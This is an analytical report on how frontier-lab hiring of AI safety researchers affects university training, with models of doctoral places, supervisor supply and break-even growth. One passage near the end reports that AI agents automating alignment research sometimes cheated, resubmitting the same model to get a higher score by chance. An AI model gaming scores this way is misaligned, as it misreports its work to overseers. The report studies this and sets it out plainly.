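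Research on scientists who go home after working or training abroad gives some idea of how valuable a return is. The most detailed evidence comes from Africa. Since 1988 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has paid for African scientists to train at American universities so that they can go back and work on AIDS. Fry and Ganguli (2023), in *Return on Returns*, traced 426 people who received long-term training by 2014, of whom 244 went home and continued to publish research.

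Fry and Ganguli measured how returning trainees affected their colleagues. They compared scientists whose institution received a trainee with scientists of similar career age and publication record at African institutions that did not. They looked at people already working on related diseases and checked how their output changed after the trainee arrived. The colleagues published more, particularly with co-authors in other countries, won more grants, and were cited more often in health policy documents.

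The gains in colleagues' publications were similar when Fry and Ganguli left out papers that the returnee had co-written, so most of the gains did not come from returnees adding colleagues' names to their own papers. This suggests that returnees mainly introduced colleagues to scientists in America. In their review, Batista and colleagues put the rise at 12 per cent.

Fry and Ganguli's main comparison included about 14 colleagues for each returnee. If each colleague published 12 per cent more, the combined increase would equal the output of 1.7 additional scientists, not counting the returnee's own work. University safety groups are often smaller, and in a group with five other researchers, the same effect would equal the output of 0.6 of a researcher.

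Other studies in the review also suggest that returnees contribute more through the knowledge they pass on than through their own work. Top school pupils from Pacific countries who became researchers and returned home from abroad had no greater research impact than similar people who never left, but they were the main source of research knowledge from abroad. Foreign scientists with Fulbright fellowships, which pay for study in the United States and require them to return home afterwards, were cited 90 per cent more in their own countries than a comparison group. At a large company in India, employees whom the personnel department happened to assign to managers who had returned from abroad filed more American patents.

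How much colleagues benefit from a returning scientist depends on the contacts they already have. *Bridging the Gap*, an earlier study of the African programme, found that the gains went to scientists who had no existing ties to leading institutions abroad. Fry and Ganguli cite similar evidence from China, where a government scheme recruited Chinese scholars back from overseas. The returnees' new colleagues published more with foreign co-authors, but only at lower-ranked universities, because researchers at the best ones already had foreign contacts.

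A safety researcher who returned from Anthropic to Berkeley would therefore probably add less than one who went to a department where nobody knew anyone at a lab. She would also be more likely to choose Berkeley, since people with a choice tend to prefer strong departments. A former lab employee may have to keep the most useful parts of what she learned confidential, whereas a scientist who trained at an American university could teach colleagues everything she had learned there. The former lab employee could still tell colleagues which problems the labs care about, and recommend their students to people who trust her judgement.

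The NIH programme encouraged its African researchers to return by selecting people who seemed likely to go home, giving them money to restart their research and asking them to sign agreements to return. A survey in 2002 found that more than 80 per cent had gone home, including some who went into government and other work outside research. Lab employees normally face no such conditions. The closest equivalent a university can offer is leave like Li's from Stanford, which keeps a post open for a year or two. Leave makes it easier to return, but the department usually cannot appoint a permanent replacement in the meantime. If the professor decides to stay at the lab, the department has also lost the time in which it could have hired one.

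## Who is left to teach

When a lab hires a new graduate, her university loses one researcher. When it hires her supervisor, the university also loses the students he would have trained before someone replaced him. The basic brain-gain model leaves out teachers and treats training as open to everyone who wants it. That was roughly true for Filipino nursing students once private colleges had added places. But a doctoral student needs a supervisor, several years of stipend and often a lot of computing power, and applicants cannot train if any of these runs short.

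### When every place is full

Let A be the number of professors who supervise safety doctorates, and k the number of students each of them brings to graduation in a year. Universities can then train at most k × A people a year. If D is the number of suitable people who want to train,

N = the smaller of D and k × A

Suppose that 40 professors each graduate one student a year, and that 200 qualified people apply for the 40 places. Labs then start hiring more, and the prospect of those jobs raises applications to 300. Professors now admit about one applicant in seven instead of one in five, but they still train only 40 students, so every extra graduate the labs hire is one fewer for universities.

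A limit on places also changes the earlier worked example, in which universities trained 100 + 300p people and kept more than 100 of them until labs hired two thirds. If universities have only 160 places, these fill up when labs hire one trainee in five. The number who stay in universities peaks at that point, at 128, and falls below 100 once labs hire more than 37.5 per cent.

The extra applicants may still do some good. When the number of places is fixed and admissions work reasonably well, having more applicants should raise the ability of those admitted. Schiff's worry that the prospect of leaving attracts weaker students applies only if there is room to admit them. But an applicant with an excellent record who wants a lab job may take the place of someone slightly weaker who would have stayed in academia, and a professor reading their applications has no good way to tell them apart.

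### How the number of supervisors changes

New supervisors come from the graduates who stay. Let r be the share of those graduates who become supervisors, d the share of supervisors who retire each year, and q the share whom labs hire each year. If places are full, the number of supervisors grows only when

r × (1 − p) × k > d + q

This example uses invented figures and starts with 100 supervisors. Each supervisor graduates one student a year, 15 per cent of the graduates who stay in universities become supervisors, and 5 per cent of existing supervisors retire or join labs each year. If labs hire half of the graduates, 7.5 of the 50 who stay become supervisors and five existing supervisors leave, so the number of supervisors grows by 2.5 per cent a year. If labs hire 70 per cent of graduates, only 4.5 become supervisors and the number shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. After 20 years, there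 would be 164 supervisors in the first case and 90 in the second. The number would stay constant if labs hired two thirds of graduates.

In this example, a graduate who stays has a 15 per cent chance of becoming a supervisor. Hiring one supervisor therefore reduces universities' future teaching as much as hiring six or seven graduates who would otherwise have stayed. It also reduces teaching immediately, whereas those graduates would not have supervised anyone for years.

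Rough empirical figures are available for computing as a whole. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* covers doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada, and the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* counts those departments' students and degrees.

| | Example | Computing in general |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates per supervisor a year (k) | 1 | About 0.6 |
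| Share of retained graduates who become supervisors (r) | 0.15 | About 0.3 |
| Share of supervisors who retire each year (d) | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Share who leave for industry each year (q) | 0.02 | About 0.005 |

The first value is about 21 doctorates per department divided by about 37 tenure-track professors per department, from samples that do not match exactly. The second comes from Miserocchi and colleagues' worldwide figures for 2020 graduates, of whom 47 per cent stayed in universities and 15 per cent had tenure-track jobs. The last two use the 267 departures that departments reported in 2025. Of these, 105 were retirements and 20 were moves to non-academic jobs, including jobs in government and non-profits.

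With these values, the number of supervisors would keep growing as long as industry hired less than about 80 per cent of graduates. That is reassuring for computing, but labs may be much more eager to hire professors of alignment than professors of databases. If labs hired 5 per cent of safety supervisors a year, the threshold would fall to about 56 per cent.

The weakest assumption here is that r stays the same however many graduates remain. If universities have a fixed number of professorships, doubling the number of candidates halves each candidate's chance of getting one. An engineer at Rutgers University who co-wrote a study of tenure-track jobs told the science magazine Undark (2025) that engineering has a "huge oversupply" of people with doctorates if only academic posts are counted. If safety research is in the same position, labs could hire many graduates without reducing the number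 of supervisors, because other candidates would fill the posts. The quality of supervisors might still fall.

The model also leaves out professors who take up safety after years in another branch of machine learning. In a field with 40 supervisors, one such professor a year adds 2.5 per cent, as much as the growth in the first case above. The jump in safety papers soon after ChatGPT's release suggests that many established researchers changed topic.

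### What students lose when a professor leaves

No known study measures how many fewer safety researchers a university trains after a lab hires one of its professors. The closest evidence about AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), which found that after AI professors left a university, its students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them.

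To find the departures, the economists Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities, partly by using the names of reviewers for three large AI conferences. They identified 211 tenured or tenure-track professors who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Seventy of the 211 kept a university post. In their 2022 manuscript, Gofman and Jin checked four universities and found that their search had covered about 71 per cent of the AI professors there, so they probably missed some departures.

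They then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. For each university and year, they compared the number of future founders who graduated with the share of AI professors who had left in the previous six years. They controlled for lasting differences between universities and for trends that affected all of them.

When the share of AI professors leaving tenured posts rose by two percentage points a year, the number of future founders fell by about 5 per cent. The average university had seven AI professors, so a rise of that size is close to losing one of them in six years. When the share leaving four to six years before a founder graduated was 1.2 percentage points higher, the founder's start-up raised about 20 per cent less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average.

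Unexpectedly, professors' departures four to six years before students graduated reduced the number of founders, but departures in the last three years had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin argue that students who arrive after a professor leaves learn nothing from him, while those already enrolled have learned something. If doctorates in AI safety follow the same pattern, a department that loses a supervisor in 2026 may not see the full damage until after 2030.

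The losses came from tenured professors leaving, and were larger when those professors worked on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, or taught in a top-ten computer science department. These departures affected graduates with master's degrees and doctorates, but had no significant effect on those with only a bachelor's degree. Departures of untenured professors made no measurable difference, perhaps because untenured professors supervise fewer doctoral students and some of those who left had been denied tenure.

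Gofman and Jin considered whether professors had taken their best students with them. If they had, the effect should have been strongest soon after a departure, and it was not. They also checked whether strong applicants had gone elsewhere, using 424 AI doctoral students who had won prestigious fellowships early in their studies. The number of these students enrolling at a university did not fall after its professors left. This suggests that departments can still attract good students after losing staff, as long as somebody remains to teach them.

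Start-ups are a poor measure of research training. A graduate who joins a safety team instead of founding a company lowers the number of founders without any loss to safety research. The average university also produced only about two of these founders every three years, so a 5 per cent fall means about one fewer founder every 30 years. Professors also do not leave at random. A university in decline might lose professors and entrepreneurs alike, although start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no similar fall.

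The harm seems to depend on who replaces the departing professor. In *The AI brain drain*, Gofman (2021) described follow-up work with Jin that found no measurable effect on the number of start-ups when the replacement was of similar standing. The effect was larger when the replacement was untenured or came from a lower-ranked university. Professors who kept a part-time university post caused more harm than those who left completely, because they were busy elsewhere and their university could not hire a full-time successor. They also tended to be the most prominent, so their students had more to lose. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because they drew on an early sample with fewer than half the start-ups in the later one.

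The most convincing evidence on how losing professors affects doctoral students comes from Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most professors were civil servants. The country had 224 mathematics professors, and 41 of them had lost their posts by the end of 1934. Göttingen lost ten of 17 and the University of Berlin five of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none.

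Good students usually choose good departments, which makes it hard to tell how much the professors contribute. Waldinger (*Quality Matters*, 2010) addressed this problem by studying the Nazi government's expulsion of professors, because the government did not choose whom to expel by how well their students were doing. He followed 690 people who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938, and compared students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that did not.

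He measured the quality of a department by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. A fall in quality of one standard deviation reduced a student's chance of publishing her thesis in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, and her chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. These effects are large, since only 24 per cent of all students published in such a journal and 19 per cent became full professors.

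The second result affects the supply of future supervisors. If losing the best professors lowered r from 0.15 to 0.10 in the earlier example, and labs hired half of graduates, the number of supervisors would stop growing instead of rising by 2.5 per cent a year.

The expelled mathematicians were 43 years old on average, compared with 50 for those who remained. They were 18 per cent of the professors but accounted for 47 per cent of output when Waldinger weighted papers by citations. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that companies also tend to recruit younger and highly cited researchers. Students whose supervisors were highly cited suffered most from the expulsions, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

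Replacing the expelled mathematicians usually took years, because few suitable researchers were without a post and the German states did not want to pay both a pension to an expelled professor and a salary to his successor. A university has a similar problem when one of its professors is on leave at a lab.

The expulsions affected students more than the professors who stayed. A companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of a professor's departmental colleagues made no difference to his output, although the quality of his co-authors did. A safety researcher whose colleagues join Anthropic may therefore keep publishing as well as before, especially if she still writes papers with them. A dean who judged the department by its publications could miss the harm to its students.

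The comparison is loose in other ways. The expelled professors were persecuted, and most soon had to leave Germany, so they could not keep advising their students even informally. A professor who moves from Berkeley to a lab in San Francisco can keep advising her current students until they graduate. Waldinger also studied only people who finished their doctorates, so his results show how well universities trained mathematicians but provide little evidence about how many they trained.

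### Whether places are the limit in 2026

The number of applicants per doctoral place in AI safety would help show whether a shortage of places limits how many researchers universities train, but the available figures cover computing as a whole. In the United States, doctoral places had become scarcer by 2025.

In the 89 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 per cent in 2025, associate professors by 1.1 per cent and full professors by 5.4 per cent. It was the only year since 2020 in which all three ranks fell. Together they shrank by nearly 5 per cent, although the departments still had about 12 per cent more tenure-track professors than five years earlier.

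Departments also struggled to recruit. In 2025 they filled 360 of the 477 tenure-track posts they had open. Associate professors, who are often experienced enough to take over a research group, were the hardest to hire, with 26 of 46 posts filled. Of the reasons departments gave for unfilled posts of any kind, 46 per cent were that candidates had turned down offers, and 21 per cent were that no one met the department's goals. The Rutgers engineer's claim of oversupply could still be true if many people want to be professors but departments compete for the same few.

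The association did not report where candidates who declined went instead. It found that 101 of the 267 departing staff took academic jobs elsewhere, five times as many as took jobs outside academia. Moves between universities do not change the total number of supervisors. Losses to industry were too small to explain much of the fall in computing staff, though they could be large in a specialism as small as AI safety. General university cuts do not seem to explain the fall either, because tenure-track numbers across all subjects rose by 7 per cent in 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive (2026), a news site for university administrators.

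Today's graduates will need time to fill the gaps. Only 17 per cent of new assistant professors came straight from a doctorate, while 38 per cent came from postdoctoral posts. Someone who graduates in 2026 and spends two years as a postdoc might take on her first student in 2029 and see that student graduate in 2034.

Universities are admitting fewer students too. In the 119 departments that reported both years, new doctoral enrolments fell by 12.8 per cent, from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025. The drop in computer science alone was 15 per cent. The number of doctorates awarded rose by 14.4 per cent over the same period because the large classes of the early 2020s were finishing. The Computing Research Association expects the smaller intake to mean fewer doctorates in the early 2030s and fewer candidates for academic jobs.

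A smaller intake could result from fewer places, applicants or visas. Visas matter especially in computing, where departments accept far more international doctoral students than domestic ones, according to the Computing Research Association. But money has clearly been a problem across American universities, and the Association of American Universities links cuts in graduate admissions directly to falling and unpredictable federal research funding. In physics, from which some safety researchers come, the number of first-year graduate students fell by an estimated 7 to 9 per cent in autumn 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025). More than half of the programmes that had planned a smaller intake gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason.

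A professor who is unsure of her next grant cannot promise a student five years of pay, however many people apply. If computing departments cut their intake for the same reason physics departments did, higher lab salaries would do little to increase the number of doctorates until grant funding recovered.

The number of new doctoral students in AI safety could still grow while the total in computing shrinks. If safety's share rose from a hypothetical 5 per cent to 6 per cent, its numbers would increase slightly despite a 15 per cent fall in the total. Some of the extra safety students would need supervisors who currently work on something else.

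Outside universities, the main shortage is of people who can supervise. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that even when they have funding, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. Some larger organisations had supervisors with time to spare but could not get approval for more staff.

Fellowships only partly fit this account. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many accept under 3 per cent of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. Their organisers may think too few applicants are good enough. They may also be missing good people, since a small team reading thousands of applications cannot spend long on each. Either way, adding places would not by itself train more researchers.

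The cost of computing can also limit the number of doctoral students. At the monthly rates that Anthropic and MATS pay for their fellows' computing, five years of it would cost $900,000 and $480,000 respectively, while a stipend of $40,000 a year would cost $200,000. A professor whose students needed that much computing could afford far fewer of them. Most students would probably choose cheaper topics, so a lack of computing may change what students study more than how many there are.

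In 2026, the number of places probably limits American doctorates more than the number of people who want them does. The evidence is weaker for safety than for computing in general, and it does not cover Britain or the rest of Europe, where governments fund doctorates differently.

### What could add places

The simplest remedy where supervisors have time but no funds is to give students their own scholarships. Companies have long paid for some of these. Google, Facebook, Nvidia and Qualcomm all sponsored doctoral fellowships that Gofman and Jin used to identify strong students, as did the National Science Foundation, NASA and a family foundation. Gofman and Jin found 424 winners over nine years, or about 47 a year, which is few compared with the roughly 3,000 students who start computing doctorates annually.

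Private donors could not easily replace federal funding for the whole subject. Departments admitted 437 fewer doctoral students in 2025 than the year before. Five years of stipends for that many students would cost about $87 million, before fees, overheads and computing, and donors would have to raise the same amount again for each new intake. If 5 per cent of those students would have worked on safety, their stipends would cost about $4.4 million, which philanthropists who already care about AI risk could plausibly provide.

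*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen people worldwide who make grants for AI safety, and describes the posts as hard to fill. Grants to universities might suit such a small group, because one grant to a good professor can pay for several students over five years, and the professor does the work of choosing them.

Stipends are of little use in a department with nobody left to supervise students. Gofman's finding about replacements suggests that when a professor leaves, universities should move quickly and spend heavily to hire a successor of similar standing. But that means hiring at the senior ranks, and departments failed to fill 43 per cent of their associate professor posts in 2025.

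A grant that persuades an established machine-learning professor to take on safety students avoids that search. She already has a post, a group and the right to supervise doctorates, so the number of safety supervisors rises as soon as she changes topic. Donors would have to check that her research had really changed. She may know little about AI safety at first, so her early students may have a less expert supervisor than the one who left.

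Labs can give money or computing power. Credits for using a company's models help with evaluations more than with interpretability, because a student doing interpretability would need general computing power to run open models. Either kind of gift threatens a professor's independence if all her students rely on one lab. A fund that several labs paid into, with outsiders choosing the recipients, would reduce that threat but not remove it.

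Donations by lab staff are the closest equivalent to the money that Mexican migrants send home. Suppose a former professor earns $500,000 at a lab and gives a tenth of it to her old department each year. Her $50,000 covers slightly more than one doctoral stipend. Had she stayed and graduated doctoral students at the rate for computing in general, she would have had about three at any time, assuming each took five years to finish. She would need to give about $120,000 a year to pay for three, and someone else would still have to supervise them.

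Lab researchers can replace some of the supervision that universities lose to lab hiring by mentoring students directly, as many already do for MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. Doctoral students would need a professor as co-supervisor, because a professor must still take responsibility for the degree. The professor could check progress and the thesis while the lab researcher helped with experiments, so each could take on more students than a professor working alone. Unlike a professor who splits her week between a university and a lab, an outside mentor does not take up a university post that someone else could fill.

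The arrangement has drawbacks for the student. Her mentor may need the company's permission to publish their joint work, and may lose interest in the project if the company closes the team. But she will also get to know her mentor's colleagues, who can offer her a job, as Anthropic has done for many of its fellows.

Co-supervision is therefore likely to raise both the number of researchers trained and the share hired by labs. If labs now hire 50 per cent of graduates and each professor could graduate 50 per cent more students, universities would keep more researchers than before as long as the labs' share stayed below two thirds.

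## Estimating the net effect for AI safety

Safety research has grown quickly since 2022, and labs have hired many of the people trained in the field. Whether universities gained depends on how much of that growth the labs caused. If the extra students would have come anyway, universities have only lost the people who left. The basic break-even condition requires a training elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI safety, but a similar calculation can use the available growth figures.

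### How much of the growth labs must have caused

Suppose 100 people used to complete safety training each year and 300 do now. If half of the 300 leave for labs, universities keep 150. The labs have done universities no harm only if they attracted at least 150 of the 200 extra people to the training, or 75 per cent of the growth.

To write this generally, let G be the growth factor in the number trained (here 3) and a the share of the growth that labs caused. For each person who trained at the start, labs have attracted a × (G − 1) people and taken away p × G. Universities gain if labs attract more than they take:

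a > pG / (G − 1)

This assumes that nobody would have left without the labs, which is too harsh on them, because computing graduates have always gone to other companies. Let b be the share who would have left for industry anyway. Universities now keep (1 − p) × G people. Without the labs, G − a(G − 1) people would have trained and universities would have kept a share 1 − b of them. Universities gain if the first number is larger, which rearranges to

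a > (p − b) / (1 − b) × G / (G − 1)

If 30 per cent would have left anyway, universities would have kept 70 of every 100 people trained, and they now keep 50. Labs have therefore taken 20 of the 70 that universities would have kept, or 29 per cent. Multiplying by 3/2 gives a required share of 43 per cent, instead of 75. As a check, 43 per cent of the 200 extra people is 86, so 214 people would have trained without the labs. Universities would have kept 70 per cent of them, or 150, which is the number they keep now.

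| Growth factor (G) | p = 0.5, nobody leaves otherwise | p = 0.5, 30% leave anyway | p = 0.7, 30% leave anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No gain possible | 86% | No gain possible |
| 2 | No gain possible | 57% | No gain possible |
| 3 | 75% | 43% | 86% |
| 10 | 56% | 32% | 63% |

If growth is slow, universities lose even when labs caused all of it. They can gain only if G is greater than (1 − b)/(1 − p), which is 2 in the first column of results and 1.4 in the second. The exception is a field that would have shrunk without the labs, because a can then exceed 100 per cent. As G rises, G/(G − 1) falls towards 1, so for universities to gain in the first column, labs must have caused more than half of the growth, however fast the field grows.

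### The figures available

Nobody has counted how many people complete safety training each year, so estimates of G have to rely on proxies, which give widely different results. McAleese's headcount of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, counted about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, an increase by a factor of 3.3. The narrower count of three machine-learning conferences rose from 48 papers to 744, a factor of 15.5.

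The two paper counts cover many of the same conferences but use different definitions of safety. The broad count was more than 12 times the narrow one in 2022 but less than three times by 2025. G would also change if the headcount used a wider definition. Kidd puts the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, which would be five to ten times McAleese's figure of 400 for 2022, which also included non-technical work. However, these are guesses by two different people, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth.

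Growth also differs between areas of safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the share of safety papers on interpretability and related topics fell from 56 per cent in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while the share on attacking or constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. If the total number of safety papers had grown tenfold, the first group would have grown about sixfold and the second about 33-fold. These multiples are rough because the 2020 shares are probably based on a few dozen papers.

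The most recent figure for p is Sternlicht's 70 per cent, for new American AI doctorates in 2023. Figures for earlier graduates put b between 20 and 53 per cent. Sternlicht's series shows 20 per cent two decades earlier, while Miserocchi and colleagues report 39 per cent for 2005 and 53 per cent for 2020. The 53 per cent figure is the best available guess at the share who would have left without the frontier labs' recent hiring, though it comes from a different series than the 70 per cent and covers computer scientists in general.

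| Input | Value | Status for safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number trained (G) | 2 to 15.5, middle value 3.3 | Inferred from a headcount and from papers |
| Share who leave for industry (p) | 70% | Inferred from all American AI doctorates |
| Share who would leave anyway (b) | 20 to 53% | Inferred from earlier graduates |
| Share of growth caused by labs (a) | 0 to 100% | Assumed |
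| Anthropic fellows who join the company | 35% | Measured, by Anthropic |
| Fellows without a doctorate | 85% | Inferred from MATS fellows |
| Hired fellows who would otherwise have started a doctorate | One third | Assumed |

### If universities can add places

Outside universities, places have grown with demand. MATS is moving to three fellowship rounds a year to train more people. Suppose that universities could do the same, so that everyone whom the labs attract finds a supervisor and a stipend. With 70 per cent of graduates leaving for industry, labs must have caused at least this much of the growth:

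| Share who would leave anyway (b) | G = 2 | G = 3.3 | G = 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 72% | 52% | 39% |
| 39% | No gain possible | 73% | 54% |
| 20% | No gain possible | 90% | 67% |

With the middle value of G and the most favourable value of b, the labs leave the number of people in universities unchanged if they caused about half of the growth. If labs caused only a quarter, then for every 100 people trained at the start, about 272 would train today without the labs and 128 would stay in universities. With the labs, 330 train and 99 stay, 23 per cent fewer than without them. If labs caused three quarters of the growth, universities have 34 per cent more people than they would have had without the labs.

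Conference papers give a rough upper limit on the labs' share of the growth in safety research. In the broad count, safety made up about 9 per cent of papers in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2025. If safety had only kept pace with the rest of AI and stayed at 9 per cent, there would have been about 1,500 safety papers in 2025, so roughly 900 of the 1,400 extra papers reflect the growth of the conferences. The remaining 36 per cent of the growth reflects the labs, ChatGPT, open models and everything else that made safety more popular than other topics, and is less than the 52 per cent universities need.

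The narrow count gives a very different ceiling. If safety had kept its 2022 share of papers, it would have had about 118 in 2025 instead of 744, so labs could have caused up to 90 per cent of the growth. A net gain for universities requires them to have caused only 39 per cent. A gain is therefore possible if safety means the narrower set of topics, though the timing of the growth suggests that ChatGPT and open models caused much of it.

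Neither ceiling is strict. High pay at OpenAI and Anthropic may have drawn students into AI generally, and some of them may then have chosen safety. Paper counts are also a poor proxy for the number of researchers, particularly when established researchers change topic.

### If every place is full

Now suppose that grants and supervisors fix the number of doctoral places. The extra applicants that labs attract then don't increase the number of graduates, so a is zero. If departures rise from 53 to 70 per cent, universities keep 30 of every 100 graduates instead of 47, a fall of 36 per cent. If only 39 per cent would have left without the labs, universities keep 30 instead of 61, a fall of 51 per cent.

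Undoing the first of these losses would require funding for 57 per cent more places. Labs could provide it by paying stipends and lending mentors, which would raise *a* above zero. However, American computing departments had fewer new doctoral students in 2025 than in 2024.

Few departments reserve places for safety, so this case is too pessimistic for at least some of them. A professor with five funded students can let all five work on alignment if they ask to. Labs can then increase the number of safety doctorates without increasing the total, until there are too few supervisors who know the subject. Over the next few years, professors' willingness to allow this probably matters more than the number of places in a department.

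### If labs hire before the doctorate

A lab can also hire someone who might have become a doctoral student. Anthropic's fellowship is open to people without a doctorate, and 35 per cent of past fellows, about 70 people, joined Anthropic full-time.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15 per cent of MATS fellows have a doctorate, 20 per cent have no bachelor's degree, and their median age is 27. If Anthropic's fellows are similar, about 60 of the 70 it hired had no doctorate. If a third of those 60 would otherwise have started a doctorate in AI safety, universities lost 20 doctoral students, about nine of whom would have stayed after graduating.

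By Kidd's figures, the programme has had roughly 10,000 applications, so universities would recover the 20 students if one rejected application in 500 led to a safety doctorate that would not otherwise have happened. Even if all 60 would have started doctorates, one in 160 would be enough. Kidd suggests that people the field rejects do a doctorate in computer science or take an ordinary technology job.

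This is the most hopeful of the three cases for universities, and the least certain. Many of the 10,000 applications will have come from people who applied more than once or were heading for a doctorate anyway. The rejected applicants still need university places. Anthropic chose the 20 people it hired over almost everyone else who applied, so a university that got 20 others instead would probably have weaker students.

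### Which figure changes the answer most

The estimate is most sensitive to the share of growth that labs caused. The next table starts from the case where universities can add places, with G at 3.3, p at 70 per cent, b at 53 per cent and a at 50 per cent. On those figures, universities have 2 per cent fewer people than they would have had without the labs. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Change in retained supply |
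|---|---|---|
| Share of growth caused by labs (a) | 0 to 100% | −36% to +111% |
| Share who leave for industry (p) | 53 to 70% | +53% to −2% |
| Share who would leave anyway (b) | 20 to 53% | −42% to −2% |
| Growth in the number trained (G) | 2 to 15.5 | −15% to +20% |

The first range is so wide partly because nobody has measured a. Even if a is between 25 and 75 per cent, the result runs from −23 to +34 per cent, slightly wider than the range produced by varying p. A better headcount of the field, which people often ask for, would help much less. Universities would learn more from the experiment on new doctoral students described earlier and from a survey of where safety graduates go.

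### The years before replacements arrive

All of these figures compare two steady states, but AI safety is not in a steady state. When a lab raises its hiring, graduates leave academia that year. Students who notice the hiring will apply for the following year and then need about five more years to finish.

Suppose that 100 people complete safety doctorates each year and 47 stay in universities. In year 1, labs raise the share who leave to 70 per cent, so only 30 stay. News of the hiring doubles the number who start a doctorate each year from year 2, and universities admit them all. The larger classes graduate from year 7, after which 60 people stay each year. By then universities have lost 17 people a year for six years, or 102 in all. They gain 13 a year from then on and make up the loss in year 14. If the rise in hiring had happened in 2023, they would make up the loss in 2036.

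Universities would see some benefit sooner, because the extra doctoral students do research while they train, and by year 6 there would be 500 more of them enrolled. A department might publish more safety research than ever while losing most of its graduates. But it would have trouble teaching its students, because the people who would otherwise have become postdocs and assistant professors had gone to labs.

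A student who enrols in autumn 2026 is betting on what labs will want in about 2031. Anthropic is hiring now, but AI systems have begun to do some of the work that labs hire junior safety researchers for.

### Whether labs will still want junior researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to automate one kind of alignment work. The researchers asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in models, such as flattering the user or stating something the model privately treats as false. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents used the scores to choose what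 to try next, continuing for up to 48 hours.

On all ten faults, the agents found methods that improved the model, including on a test they had never seen. The method chosen for each fault also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

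The contest favoured the agents. They tried about 150 methods per fault and could learn from each, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. Anthropic accepts that this was not a direct comparison. It reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six people's ideas. The agents' advantage over the best human idea on deception was only 20 per cent.

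The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, though the agents also need chips to train on. An earlier Anthropic study also found that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

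These tasks were scored, so somebody first had to decide that deception mattered and build a reliable test for it. Chen and colleagues see that as the human's job, along with refining what the agents find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are too vague for anyone to check easily. Agents could then produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a lab might wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Even on the scored tasks, a monitor caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. If this objection is right, labs will need more people who can judge research, and people usually learn to do that by doing research themselves.

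Employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected something similar, with less demand for junior technical staff and more for people who open up new research. They also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. People who set research directions have reason to worry too, because the agents in the Anthropic study did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. But those agents were working on a problem for which somebody had already written the test, and that is when choosing a direction matters least.

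No lab appears to have published a forecast of how many junior safety researchers it will hire, and their leaders' comments on hiring concern staff in general. In January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said his company could feel "maybe like a slowdown in hiring" of juniors and interns, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects the company to need fewer junior and mid-level employees, the news site The Decoder reported.

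Job advertisements also support this. AIS Hiring Snapshot classed only about four of the 69 safety jobs it found in June 2026 (6 per cent) as open to people early in their careers. But many junior researchers enter through fellowships, and Anthropic is still recruiting for those. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that one manager on Anthropic's fast-growing alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them, and that such teams mainly want recruits who can soon manage others.

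On this evidence, labs will most likely keep hiring safety researchers for the next year or two but become more selective about junior candidates. Forecasts beyond that are weak because they depend on how quickly AI agents improve at research that nobody can score.

### If hiring falls while students are in training

In the earlier example, 200 people complete safety doctorates each year and 60 stay in universities. If labs cut back and the share who leave drops from 70 to 53 per cent, 94 graduates a year will want to stay. New students will notice the change, but those already enrolled will keep graduating for about six years. If universities have work for only 60 a year, about 200 people will finish in that time without the academic job they wanted. Some will take short contracts and others will leave research. Filipino nursing graduates faced the same problem when their numbers peaked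 two years after the extra American visas ran out.

Retained supply would be 94 a year during those six years, instead of 60. If enrolment later falls back to its old level, only 47 a year will stay, half as many as before the fall. A university that judged lab hiring by its own head count during the six years would conclude too early that less hiring had solved its problem.

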